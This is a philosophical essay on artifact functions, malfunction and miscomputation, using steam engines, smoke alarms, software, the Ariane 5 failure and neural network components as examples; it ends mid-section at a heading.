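Starting from the function doesn't help either. If an engine is for driving certain pumps, a designer can work out what motion it has to deliver. But another machine might deliver the same motion without being for pumps. Inferring a machine's function from its motion would be like inferring from a wet street that it has rained, when somebody may have washed the street. Kroes points out that archaeologists who infer the uses of stone tools from their shapes are choosing a plausible hypothesis, not making a deduction.

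He suggests that engineers connect structure and function through practical rules. For example, they know that running the engine makes the rods move, so they adopt the rule "to move the rods, run the engine". The rule doesn't follow logically from the causal claim, but it is reliable if that claim is well established and nothing interferes. For someone who follows the rule, the engine is a means to an end, and so it has a function.

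### De Ridder's two projects

De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, agrees that function doesn't follow from structure but doesn't think this makes technological explanations special. He first objects that practical rules are too easy to find. If the engine can tear things apart, then "to tear something apart, use the engine" is also a sound rule. A guitarist can smash loudspeakers with an electric guitar, but that isn't what guitars are for.

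He also notes that Kroes tried only one model of explanation, the deductive-nomological model, in which explaining something means deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts. Many philosophers have abandoned this model. Kroes showed that it doesn't fit the steam engine, but he didn't test several other accounts of explanation, including causal ones.

De Ridder's main point is that Kroes combined two separate tasks, justifying the claim that the engine is for pumping and explaining how it pumps. Kroes tried to do both with information that is only suitable for the second. Facts about how a heart contracts cannot establish that pumping blood is its function, and biologists who disagree about what does establish it can still agree on how hearts pump. Likewise, most people know what a telephone is for without knowing how it works.

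De Ridder uses Houkes and Vermaas's theory of use plans to explain what justifies a function claim. He calls this "passing the buck", since he leaves whatever is normative about functions for that theory to explain. Ordinary mechanistic explanation then covers how the engine pumps, by showing how its parts and their interactions produce that behaviour. An engineer can divide the pumping into heating, condensing and lifting, then find the part that does each. Or she can start with the materials and shapes of the parts and show how their combined behaviour produces pumping.

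A broken device makes this division of labour harder to maintain. Suppose someone removes the microphone from a telephone. The phone no longer transmits a voice, so nobody can explain how it does, but an engineer can still explain how it was supposed to. On de Ridder's account, the words "supposed to" come from the theory of function. But that theory requires the owner to believe that her phone can transmit her voice, and she stops believing this once she discovers that the microphone is missing. De Ridder therefore loosens the condition, so that the owner need only believe that the phone can, or *should* be able to, transmit her voice.

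This gives the right result for the phone, but it puts "should" into the theory that was meant to explain it. De Ridder answers that the "should" rests on what competent designers intended and told people, which is close to Franssen's idea that a maker's instructions amount to a promise. The owner of a new car that doesn't start can therefore say that it ought to, but if driving has always put her child to sleep and one evening it doesn't, she has only her past experience to go on.

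De Ridder's reply is convincing about how artifacts work, because we can explain how the Newcomen engine works by referring only to steam, iron, air pressure and somebody to work the valves. Purpose matters earlier, when someone decides which of the engine's many behaviours to explain. De Ridder accepts this too, remarking that people don't buy computers because they can serve as paperweights.

### Polanyi on success and failure

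Kroes found the idea of a gap between structure and function in the work of the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti, who had taken it from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In a passage Vincenti quotes, Polanyi writes that complete knowledge of a machine as an object "tells us nothing about it as a machine".

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi made the bolder claim that a machine's operational principles account for its successes, while physics and chemistry account for its failures. An operational principle is the way a machine's parts combine to achieve its purpose. The Newcomen engine, for example, condenses steam under a piston so that the atmosphere pushes the piston down. Polanyi had set out much of this in a 1954 lecture, *Rules of Rightness*. According to Mullins's notes on the lecture, he thought that operational principles are normative, can work rightly only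 within their own framework, and depend on a person who believes that they are right.

The claim is somewhat plausible at first. Instructions for condensing steam don't mention rust. The laws of chemistry apply to both a working boiler and a heap of scrap, and an engine that breaks down still obeys the laws of nature.

Suppose, though, that a mine has hard water, and limescale gradually blocks the pipe that carries cold water into the cylinder. When the attendant shuts the steam valve as usual, no cold water comes in. The steam condenses only slowly against the cylinder walls, the piston barely moves, and the mine begins to flood. As Polanyi would expect, chemistry explains the scale, which the operational principle does not cover.

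But chemistry also explains the scale on the attendant's bucket, which didn't stop the engine. To understand why scale in this pipe stopped it, one has to know that the engine works by condensing steam with cold water. So explaining the failure requires the operational principle as well. Physics is also needed to explain success, since the piston of a working engine goes down because the atmosphere has weight.

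Polanyi's division between successes and failures therefore doesn't hold in this case. Physics and chemistry explain what happens whether or not the engine works. The operational principle helps identify which events matter to the pumping, and the mine owner's purpose makes a still piston a failure. This claim is weaker than Polanyi's, but it preserves the point that interested Vincenti. The laws of physics can help an engineer analyse or even devise an operational principle, but the principle doesn't follow from them.

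### Four questions about functions

Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, start from what someone wants to know and ask whether mentioning a function helps answer it, whereas in much of this dispute, explanation is treated as one task. They require an explanation to include everything that makes a difference to whether the thing being explained happens, and nothing else.

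**Why did people produce the artifact?** One explanation of the computer mouse is that Douglas Engelbart justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. A fuller one would describe the goal, perhaps to let people give commands without touching the keyboard, as well as a plan for using the device, the designer's reasons for thinking it would work, and the managers he had to convince. Van Eck and Weber prefer the fuller explanation because a design that lacks a goal, a plan for its use or a strategy for selling it will not go into production. This explanation doesn't use the word "function", and adding it would explain nothing more. They call the explanation teleological, so they reject functions in favour of purposes.

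They also concede to a referee that a designer's belief, justified or not, is enough to start production. The function therefore explains even less here, since a firm can put a useless device on the market if its managers believe in it. The millionth mouse exists because earlier mice worked well enough for people to buy more. Even on a theory like Preston's, that history of successful use explains the production, and "function" is a short name for the history.

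Van Eck and Weber think functions are very useful for explaining why an artifact lacks a capacity that people expect it to have. Their example comes from a method that engineers in industry use to analyse faults. It describes the function of a car's brake lights by a trigger (the driver presses the pedal), an effect (the red lamps light up) and a purpose (to warn the driver behind). If the driver presses the pedal and the lamps stay dark, a mechanic should first check the circuit in the lamps and the connection to the pedal. If the lamps are on when nobody is pressing the pedal, the mechanic should check the connection first. The mechanic can ignore the heat from the lamps and most of the pedal's levers.

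Van Eck and Weber use this case against philosophers who think that an explanation always improves as it describes more of the mechanism. Their objection is sound, because a complete description of the car would make the broken wire hard to pick out. But the mechanic may not need the concept of function, since knowing that the makers wanted the lamps to light when the driver brakes would lead her to the same wire. She does need some statement of what people expected, because without one, dark lamps call for no more explanation than lit ones.

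**How does the artifact do what it does?** Engineers take an electric screwdriver apart to find out how it drives screws. In one method, they remove a single component at a time to see what the tool can no longer do. They find that the motor turns electricity into torque, heat and noise. Van Eck and Weber hold that the finished explanation describes only the parts, their behaviour and their organisation, not their functions. But to construct and understand it, one has to know that the torque contributes to driving screws and the noise doesn't. This kind of function is close to Cummins's. Once someone has chosen driving screws as the capacity to explain, which behaviours contribute to it is a causal question, so calling them functions adds a useful label but no new information.

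In one redesign project, an electric wok heated unevenly because its heating elements sat in too narrow a circular channel. The engineers' new design had a thicker bowl of a different shape. Van Eck and Weber argue that, because both bowls conduct heat, engineers can't express that the new one is better by describing behaviour alone, but they can by saying that it functions better.

Even so, the explanation seems to depend on the engineers' goal. They wanted an even temperature across the bowl, and they could measure in degrees how far each design fell short. A cook who wanted a very hot centre for searing meat might prefer the old bowl. Saying that the new bowl "functions better" is convenient when everybody shares the engineers' goal, but otherwise the speaker has to say which goal they mean.

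### Finding intentions with causal models

In all four cases, the person explaining already has some idea of what people wanted. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, asks how to find this out from data. He starts with a coffee machine. Someone who puts in a coin gets a coffee, loses the coin, and uses up some water and electricity. These effects occur together every time, so watching people use the machine will not reveal which effect they want. Compagno calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference.

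Compagno's solution is to interfere with one of the effects and see whether people still act. With a coffee machine, his experiment changes what comes out and measures how often people put coins in, whereas an ordinary causal experiment would change how often coins go in and measure how much coffee comes out.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in an office buy coffee on an ordinary day. The manager tries four changes on different days and announces each one to everyone.

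| Change to the machine | Buyers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 40 |
| It wastes no water or electricity | 40 |
| It takes the coin but gives no coffee | 0 |
| The coffee contains no caffeine | 10 |
| It gives the coin back | 70 |

Saving water and electricity makes no difference to whether people buy, so wasting them was nobody's aim. When there is no coffee, nobody buys, so people were buying to get coffee or something coffee gives them. The day without caffeine suggests that most of them wanted the coffee to keep them awake, which makes coffee the direct aim and staying awake the ultimate one. Compagno would call staying awake a "further effect", and he warns that an investigator can easily stop too early in such a chain.

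Returning the coin to buyers raises sales to 70. At one point Compagno treats any significant change in behaviour as evidence that the blocked effect was an end. By that standard, losing the coin would be one of the buyers' ends, although nobody buys coffee to lose money. The direction of the change has to count, because people act less when someone removes a result they want and more when someone removes a cost.

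The notices also matter, because without one the first few buyers on the day without coffee would put in their coins as usual. The coffee they never got can't have caused them to do so, but their expectation of coffee could have. The experiment therefore doesn't require effects to precede their causes, and its results are what we would expect from the standard answer about prior ideas.

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, give this approach a mathematical form. A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some outside influence. The standard models don't allow causal loops, but adding a person's intention as a variable can create one. If she turns on a heater because a room is cold, the temperature affects her intention, which affects the heater, which affects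 the temperature. One can remove the loop by dividing the process into time steps, but this requires measurements at several times.

Compagno and Zennaro instead join two copies of the model that share the same outside conditions. One copy represents what would happen if the person did nothing, and the other represents what actually happens. They call the result a structural final model. Let W be the weather (1 for mild, 0 for cold), H the heater (1 for on, 0 for off) and T the room temperature, with T = W + H. A star marks the values that actually occur. The person sets H* to 1 if T is below 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

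In the simplest case, the heater stays off unless somebody turns it on. T is the temperature the room would have without her action, and T* is the temperature it actually has. On a cold day, T is 0 + 0 = 0, so she sets H* to 1, and T* is 0 + 1 = 1. On a mild day, T is 1, so she sets H* to 0, and T* is also 1. Because her action depends on T, not on T*, the model avoids both the loop and backward causation.

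Researchers can also use the model to detect when somebody is intervening. In the original system, the weather has no effect on the heater, so the two should vary independently. If the heater is on mainly in cold weather, either the causal model is wrong or somebody is intervening. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases with and without an agent and found a dependence between weather and heater only when the agent was present.

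Their simulated agent behaves rather oddly, however. The heater would come on by itself half the time. On a cold day when it would have come on and warmed the room, the rule sets it to "off" and the room stays cold. By their equations, this happens in a quarter of all cases. This is consistent with their definition, since Compagno and Zennaro explicitly allow for irrational agents. But it shows that the test can detect an intervention without showing that the intervention achieves anything or that anyone would want its result.

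A thermostat would also make the heater depend on the weather. If the researchers didn't know that someone had installed one, they might mistake it for a person with intentions. The test therefore depends on an accurate causal model. It also assumes that the agent knows how the system works and that outside conditions stay much the same while she acts. And it can fail to detect a person, since someone who switched the heater at random would not make it depend on the weather.

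Compagno and Zennaro again use interference to identify an intention. They simulate a smoker whose smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and depends on the pleasure. The smoking does not change when they remove the damage, but when they remove the pleasure it falls, by their equations, from about 60 per cent of cases to none.

### What would decide the matter

Defenders of teleological explanation don't claim that a result can affect earlier events, or that the purpose of draining a mine pushes the piston. Those who prefer mechanisms concede, as de Ridder does, that a complete account of how the engine works doesn't establish what it is for. The formal work has also moved towards a position between the two. *Final models* (2023), which presented an earlier version of the approach, held that nobody can ask a teleological question within a causal model. Compagno and Zennaro still deny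 that intentions are causal variables, but their structural final model is a causal model with an extra arrow. A critic can read that arrow as the person's forecast of how cold the room will get, which is an ordinary prior cause.

Purposes add something to a purely physical account when we want to explain why one machine replaced another. Suppose a mine owner replaces his Newcomen engine with a better steam engine, and his successors replace that with an electric pump. The machines work differently, and describing each mechanism would not explain why the next one took its place. The owners switched because they wanted the water out of the mine and found cheaper ways to remove it.

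A causal theorist can accept this and add that the owners' wants were causes like any others. One test of that claim is a case in which a want causes the wanted result by accident. An engineer might want her new alarm to wake people and be so nervous about it that her hand slips and knocks a loose horn into a position where it happens to work. Her wish to wake people caused the horn to be there, but she didn't put it there in order to wake them. Philosophers of action call this a deviant causal chain. If causal theorists can say what is missing from it without using "in order to" or an equivalent, then the standard answer is enough. If they can't, purposes explain something about the people who make technology that a list of prior causes leaves out.

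## What counts as a malfunction, and whether software can have one

A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire may have malfunctioned, or its owner may have taken out the battery, in which case nothing is wrong with the alarm. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker tries to separate such cases in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an essay in Houkes and Vermaas (2009), *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics*, a special issue of the journal *Techné*.

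### Baker's two conditions

For Baker, a malfunction is an event. Something that happens with an artifact is a malfunction if and only if:

- (a) it is a failure to perform the artifact's intended function, and performing that function is physically possible; and
- (b) it occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under conditions for which somebody designed it.

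Condition (a) implies that perpetual motion machines cannot malfunction. Inventors built them for centuries and none produced perpetual motion, but Baker would not say that each one malfunctioned. She treats an amulet meant to harm its owner's enemies in the same way. She therefore agrees with Preston that a thing can have a function that nothing could perform, but denies that such a thing can malfunction. The condition has to concern whether anything could perform the function, not whether this particular object can, or it would have the same difficulty with broken parts as Cummins's theory.

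Condition (b) rules out a car that won't start because it has no petrol, and a computer that does nothing useful because a two-year-old is at the keyboard. It fits tools better than safety devices, since nobody operates a smoke alarm when there is no smoke. A household could be said to use its alarm all night, as it uses the lock on the front door. Even then, if the sensor fails in March and there is no smoke until June, Baker's definition implies that nothing has malfunctioned in the meantime, although most people would say the alarm had been faulty since March. She offers the definition only as a first attempt, and adding a condition about what the alarm would do in smoke would probably fix it.

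Baker lists several sources of malfunction. A manufacturer may choose a metal that is too soft for a key, or use mortar with too much sand. The design may be bad, as with the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tanks exploded on impact. Damage can also make a sound object malfunction. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 because its left wing was damaged during the launch.

Baker also argues that malfunctions are real. Some metaphysicians hold that, strictly speaking, the shuttle was only a collection of particles in a certain arrangement, and that only the arrangement changed when it broke up. Baker replies that malfunctions, like debts and driving licences, do exist, even though they could not exist in a world without beliefs and intentions. Her two conditions are useful whether or not she is right about this.

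### Whether a dead alarm is still an alarm

*Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction* (Jespersen and Carrara, 2011) points out that "malfunctioning" could be read in two ways. On the subsective reading, a malfunctioning alarm is still an alarm, just as a skilful surgeon is a surgeon, whereas on the privative reading it is not an alarm, just as a forged banknote is not a banknote. On either reading, it lacks the disposition to function as an alarm.

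Suppose the law requires a landlord to provide an alarm on every floor, and none of his alarms work. He has provided useless alarms on the subsective reading and no alarms on the privative reading. Legislators who write "working alarm" seem to assume the subsective reading, since "working" would otherwise be redundant.

On the privative reading, neither a dead alarm nor an empty plastic disc is an alarm, which makes it hard to explain why only the dead alarm has malfunctioned. Pointing out that it used to be an alarm doesn't help with a unit that left the factory with a cracked joint and never worked. The subsective reading handles both units, and it fits Houkes and Vermaas's demand that a broken artifact should keep its function. It does need a limit, because nobody would call the lump of melted plastic left after a fire a malfunctioning alarm.

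### Five ways in which an alarm can let people down

| Failure | Example | Malfunction, on Baker's definition? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken part | A solder joint cracks, and the horn stays silent in smoke | Yes | Repair or replace this alarm |
| Bad design | The sensor sits at an angle that scattered light never reaches | Yes | Change the design and recall the model |
| Misuse | The owner tapes over the vents while painting and forgets the tape | No | Remove the tape and warn the owner |
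| Wrong setting | The owner hangs the alarm in a shed that is too cold for its battery | No | Move it, or buy one made for the cold |
| Purpose missed | The horn sounds, but the family blame burnt toast and stay in bed | No | Change something besides the horn, such as how the family respond |

The main practical reason to distinguish these failures is that they call for different remedies, but some cases are hard to classify. If thousands of owners forget the tape, the misuse starts to look like bad design, since the maker should perhaps have expected it and supplied a bright cover that nobody could overlook. If the leaflet recommends the alarm for sheds, the cold shed is no longer a wrong setting. Whether the setting is wrong depends on what the maker told people, which fits Franssen's view that instructions amount to a promise.

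The family who blame the toast may also have a good excuse if steam from the shower has set off the alarm twenty times this year and they have learned to ignore it. Such an alarm always sounds when there is smoke, so Baker's definition doesn't obviously apply to it, but the false alarms still seem to be a fault.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) say that an artifact "misfunctions" when it produces an unintended and unwanted effect, even though it may do what it is supposed to do. Their example is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

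They use "dysfunction" for the more familiar kind of malfunction. An individual artifact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it always leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits the target as often as other guns of the same type.

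Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera should perform its function. Someone might object that the function is to take pictures without burning anybody, so the overheating camera fails at it. Floridi and colleagues reply, much as Vaesen did about shavers, that a function that excluded every possible harm would never be fully stated.

An unwanted effect counts as a misfunction only if comparable artifacts avoid it without extraordinary effort. A car that squeals is misfunctioning because cars don't have to squeal, whereas a petrol car pollutes even in perfect order. As cleaner cars become cheap, Floridi and colleagues expect that people may come to regard exhaust fumes as a misfunction too. An unchanged car could then start to misfunction because another firm had built a better one. For the alarm in the steamy bathroom, it matters whether comparable alarms can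 distinguish steam from smoke.

Because dysfunction depends on a comparison with other things of the same type, a whole type cannot dysfunction. If every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, Floridi and colleagues would say that the model was badly designed, but that no single camera was dysfunctioning. Baker would count those failures as malfunctions caused by bad design. This disagreement matters a great deal for software, because nearly every software fault is in the type.

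### From specification to execution

In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. An error of functioning occurs when a physical fault prevents the machine from carrying out its instructions. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine carries out its instructions but still doesn't achieve what people wanted. The philosophers Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero expanded this distinction in 2013 into a taxonomy of miscomputations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* summarises. Fresco and Primiero describe a computing system at several levels, from what people want down to the running machine, and identify what can go wrong at each.

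The table applies the levels to a smoke alarm with a small computer inside.

| Level | What can go wrong | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | The makers want the alarm to sound within one second of any smoke, and also to ignore smoke that lasts less than ten seconds | Mistake |
| Specification | The document covers smoke but leaves out the low-battery warning that the makers wanted | Failure |
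| Algorithm | The procedure averages the readings over an hour, so it reacts to a fire far too late | Failure |
| Program | A line of code breaks the rules of the programming language | Slip |
| Execution | A memory cell wears out and changes a stored number | Operational malfunction |

These names are based on three kinds of error. Conceptual errors are inconsistencies, such as the makers' two demands about timing. Material errors are mismatches between what somebody produced and what the level above required. Both can occur at any level. For example, an invalid arrangement of circuits is a conceptual error in hardware. Performable errors, the only kind that resembles a cracked solder joint, come from faulty hardware and appear only during execution.

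The levels also help an engineer choose an explanation. If the program contains a slip, the engineer only needs to show that the code doesn't match the specification. Describing every circuit involved would only hide the problem, as it would with the car's brake lights.

### Whether the computer has made an error

Fresco and Primiero count a programmer's error as a miscomputation. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, replies that someone else's error cannot make a computer in good physical order miscompute. He relies on Gualtiero Piccinini's account of a computer as a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule. The mechanism has no access to what the programmer meant. If she types a plus sign where she wanted a multiplication sign, the computer computes correctly when it adds.

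Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, reported that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if somebody put in the wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion behind the question. Dewhurst argues that a program, like the figures, is something people put in. Piccinini allows more kinds of miscomputation than Dewhurst does. A machine can miscompute relative to its designer's intentions, to the blueprint, or to what somebody actually built, as well as through bad programming and bad use.

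A later paper, *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020), extends the argument to broken hardware. Suppose a fire panel sounds its horn only when a smoke sensor and a heat sensor both respond. Each sends 5 volts or nothing, and a component called an AND gate switches on the horn if the total is above 7 volts. Heat then damages the gate and lowers its threshold to 3 volts. A signal from either sensor is now enough, so the gate computes OR instead of AND.

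Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned as a component. But he denies that it miscomputes, because the rule it follows is the one its physical structure embodies, which is now OR. If the panel catches fire, it doesn't miscompute either, since it has stopped computing.

This argument has the same drawback as Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If a machine's present structure always determines the rule it follows, no machine can break its rule. Dewhurst accepts this consequence and says he isn't trying to ban the word "miscomputation" from everyday use. He thinks the word misleads people because it covers faults that need quite different repairs.

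In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Chris Tucker suggests a less drastic answer. Tucker concentrates on a system's actual function, what it really computes, while most philosophers have concentrated on its proper function, what it is supposed to compute. As Dewhurst explains the view, a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. The damaged gate actually computes OR but is supposed to compute AND. Dewhurst grants that such mismatches are what people usually mean by miscomputation, so Dewhurst and Tucker disagree mostly about whether to use the word. Their disagreement would be larger if computing always involved representing something. A panel that registered "no fire" during a fire would then misrepresent the building, and Dewhurst admits that this might count as a miscomputation.

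### Why a program might be unable to malfunction

Floridi and colleagues ask about the program instead of the machine that runs it. They treat the compiled program as a type and each executable copy as a token, so the copy of a word processor on somebody's laptop is a token of the type that its makers compiled. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A copy dysfunctions only if it does its job less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of copies of its type.
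2. All copies of a type contain the same instructions, so they all do the same thing on sound hardware.
3. If one copy does worse because of a scratched disc or a bad memory chip, the fault is in the hardware.
4. Therefore no copy can dysfunction.
5. A copy misfunctions only if it has a side effect that normal copies of its type lack. Since the copies are all alike, there are no normal ones to compare it with, and so no copy can misfunction.
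6. A type can have a side effect that a comparable type lacks, and in this loose sense software can misfunction. But the cause is always an error in the design or the specification.

They illustrate the argument against dysfunction with a program that should multiply two numbers but, because of a slip, adds them. Given 2 and 3, it returns 5. Every copy does so, and none is worse than the others. Strictly, they say, one should judge these copies as adding programs, and as adding programs they are perfect. The program is a wrong design and not a failed copy of a right one. (It would even pass a careless test, since 2 and 2 make 4 either way.)

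Their example for the fifth step is a patch for the online game *EVE Online*. In 2008 its developers gave one file the same name, boot.ini, as a file that the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Each player saw the problem on one machine, but every copy of the patch had the same error. For type misfunction, they imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever somebody switches from English to a right-to-left language and indents the text. OpenOffice Writer does the same job without restarting, so this version of Word misfunctions by comparison.

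If the argument works, Millikan was wrong to say that the members of any functional category can always be defective. Some engineers think similarly. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes software as pure design, which can contain errors but cannot fail, because a failure is an event and a design error is there from the start. It argues that this view has a practical benefit, because engineers then look for accidents in which every component worked as designed.

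Steps 2 and 3 are plausible for a program considered by itself, but the standard of comparison in step 1 is weak. Buyers of a multiplication program expect it to multiply because the maker told them it would, not because they surveyed other copies. Every copy falls short of the specification. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that a camera model which never takes pictures might count as dysfunctioning in comparison with cameras in general. They also compare Word with word processors in general when they discuss side effects. It is hard to see why we may not compare the adding program with multiplication programs in general and conclude that it dysfunctions. They are still right that copies of one program don't wear out or vary as alarms do. This is important, but less surprising than the claim that software cannot malfunction.

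It is also difficult to say what the design is supposed to match. Petricek (2015) observes in *Miscomputation in Software Development* that calling a program faulty requires some specification outside the code, and that large systems rarely have a complete one. When nobody wrote down what should happen, it may be unclear whether a surprising result is an error.

### De Haas and Houkes on control and self-containedness

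Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that a correct program may go wrong because of a faulty compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. They answer that the compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to it, and the error is in the compiler's design. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) criticize the view behind this kind of answer, that every failure is due to either hardware or design. They argue that the case for this view rests on two presuppositions, which they also find throughout the software engineering literature.

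One is complete control, the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour by writing its software. De Haas and Houkes reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it. Even a procedure that takes only two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion of them every second would take nearly 600 years. Mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once, but it shows only that a program matches its specification, not that the hardware will work correctly.

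This point is a stronger argument against blaming engineers than against calling the faults design errors. A bridge or a program can have a design error that no engineer could have found.

The other presupposition, self-containedness, is more important to the argument. It is the view that a piece of software is a complete unit that one can assess separately from everything around it. De Haas and Houkes answer that many people's activities now come between writing a program and running it, so a digital artifact's performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error.

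Suppose a smoke alarm sends warnings to an app, and two neighbours install the same app on the same model of phone. One of them installs an operating system update that suspends idle apps to save power, and her next warning arrives twenty minutes late. Her phone has no hardware fault, the operating system does what its makers intended, and the app worked on every system that existed when its developers released it. Yet her copy of the app is now less reliable than her neighbour's, which step 2 of the argument seemed to rule out.

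Floridi and colleagues could say that somebody made a design error, either in the app or in the update. But if they say this about every bad result on sound hardware, their conclusion becomes true by definition. A better reply is that the app is now in the wrong setting, like the alarm in the cold shed. The late warning would then be neither a malfunction nor a design error. This supports de Haas and Houkes's claim that these failures are not all design errors, though it doesn't establish that the app malfunctioned. Unlike the alarm, software can end up in a different setting overnight without being moved.

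The dispute affects who is responsible for software failures. If every software failure that isn't a hardware fault is a design error, and only designers are responsible for design errors, then software engineers bear more responsibility than the people who make alarms or bridges. De Haas and Houkes reject the premises and therefore the conclusion. In a January 2025 notice on the website Understanding Software, they write that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer. This doesn't excuse the programmer who typed a plus sign. But deciding who is responsible for the late warning requires finding out what the app's developers had promised, whether the phone's makers announced the change, and what each could reasonably have expected of the other.

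In *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, De Haas (2026) defends the view that a program's function should reflect the effect its designer intended it to have on its surroundings. On this view, the alarm app's function is to warn somebody, and executing its instructions is only the means of doing so. An app that executes them perfectly but warns nobody in time has therefore failed to perform its function.

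### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported in July that the cause lay in software reused from the smaller Ariane 4. The board traced the failure through these steps:

1. Two identical units, one active and one in reserve, measured the rocket's movement and attitude. They ran much the same software as on Ariane 4.
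2. One routine in it aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that they could resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, so the routine served no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers kept it because it had worked well.
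3. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
4. Programmers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four of them and left three without protection, including this one, because they expected the values to stay within range and wanted to limit the load on the processor.
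5. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The reserve unit did so, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later.
6. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart and destroyed itself.

On Baker's definition, the rocket as a whole malfunctioned, because competent people launched it under the conditions for which they had designed it and it didn't reach orbit. The measuring unit is harder to classify. It was used in the wrong setting if its design conditions were those of Ariane 4, but it malfunctioned because of a bad design if they were those of Ariane 5, for which the project had adopted it. The board found that the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's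 specification. This supports the first classification, although the same people chose both the unit and the setting.

Under Fresco and Primiero's taxonomy, this was not an operational malfunction, because no hardware broke. Omitting the trajectory was a failure in the specification, and the unprotected conversion was a material error at a lower level. Fresco and Primiero would still call the result a miscomputation, but Dewhurst would disagree because the processor followed all its instructions, including the one to shut down.

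The case fits the account of Floridi and colleagues well. Two copies of one program met the same conditions and stopped in the same way, as their second step implies, so neither copy dysfunctioned. At most, the type misfunctioned compared with a possible version that switched off the alignment routine at lift-off. The board similarly blamed errors of specification and design, and remarked that software does not fail in the sense that a mechanical system does.

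The evidence from Ariane 5 is mixed for de Haas and Houkes. The same routine was harmless on one rocket and disastrous on another, so nobody could have judged it by reading the code alone. This counts against self-containedness. But the failure did involve a design error, so it does not show that software can fail without one. The case supports them better on responsibility, because the supplier had followed its specification in making the unit shut down, and partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect.

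The classification also matters for preventing such a loss. The programme had provided a reserve unit because its engineers expected random hardware faults, which seldom occur in two units at once. The reserve unit gave no protection against a design error that both units shared. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, and concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the error.

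## Whether the parts of a trained neural network have functions

After Ariane 5 broke up, the inquiry board could find out why programmers had left a variable unprotected. Nobody could answer a similar question about the inside of a trained neural network. Such a network is a program made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Engineers choose the architecture (the kinds of units and how they connect), the data, and a score that measures how good each output is. A training procedure then changes the weights little by little, in whatever direction improves the score. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of the company's Claude models don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

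Suppose a manufacturer wants a smoke alarm that ignores steam. Its engineers record the light sensor's readings in smoky kitchens and steamy bathrooms, label each recording, and train a small network to tell the two apart. When they later examine the trained network, they find a unit that becomes active whenever the reading rises quickly. It is natural to say that the unit is for detecting fast rises, although nobody put it there to do that or knew it existed before then.

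### Functions without beliefs

Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

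On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the engineers couldn't ascribe a function to the unit before they examined the network, because they had no beliefs about what it could do or how it helped the alarm. Afterwards they could acquire such beliefs and pass them on to other people along with the instructions for the alarm. On this view, they became entitled to say what the unit is for on the day they looked, although it had been doing the same thing since training ended. As with Kroes's archaeologist, this explains when people may ascribe a function to something, but not what gave it the function.

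As stated, Hurshman's argument covers only functions that come from intentions. Hearts have no functions of that kind either, yet most people think they are for pumping blood. So someone could accept the argument and look for another basis for saying that the parts of a network have functions.

One option is to treat a unit's present causal role as its function. Rabiza describes a mechanistic strategy for explaining deep learning systems, in which researchers identify the functionally relevant components (neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activity) and work out their roles by decomposition. This is close to Cummins's theory, and it suits a researcher who wants to know how a network produces an output. It shares that theory's drawback of giving no reason to say that a component has done its job badly.

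### Training as selection

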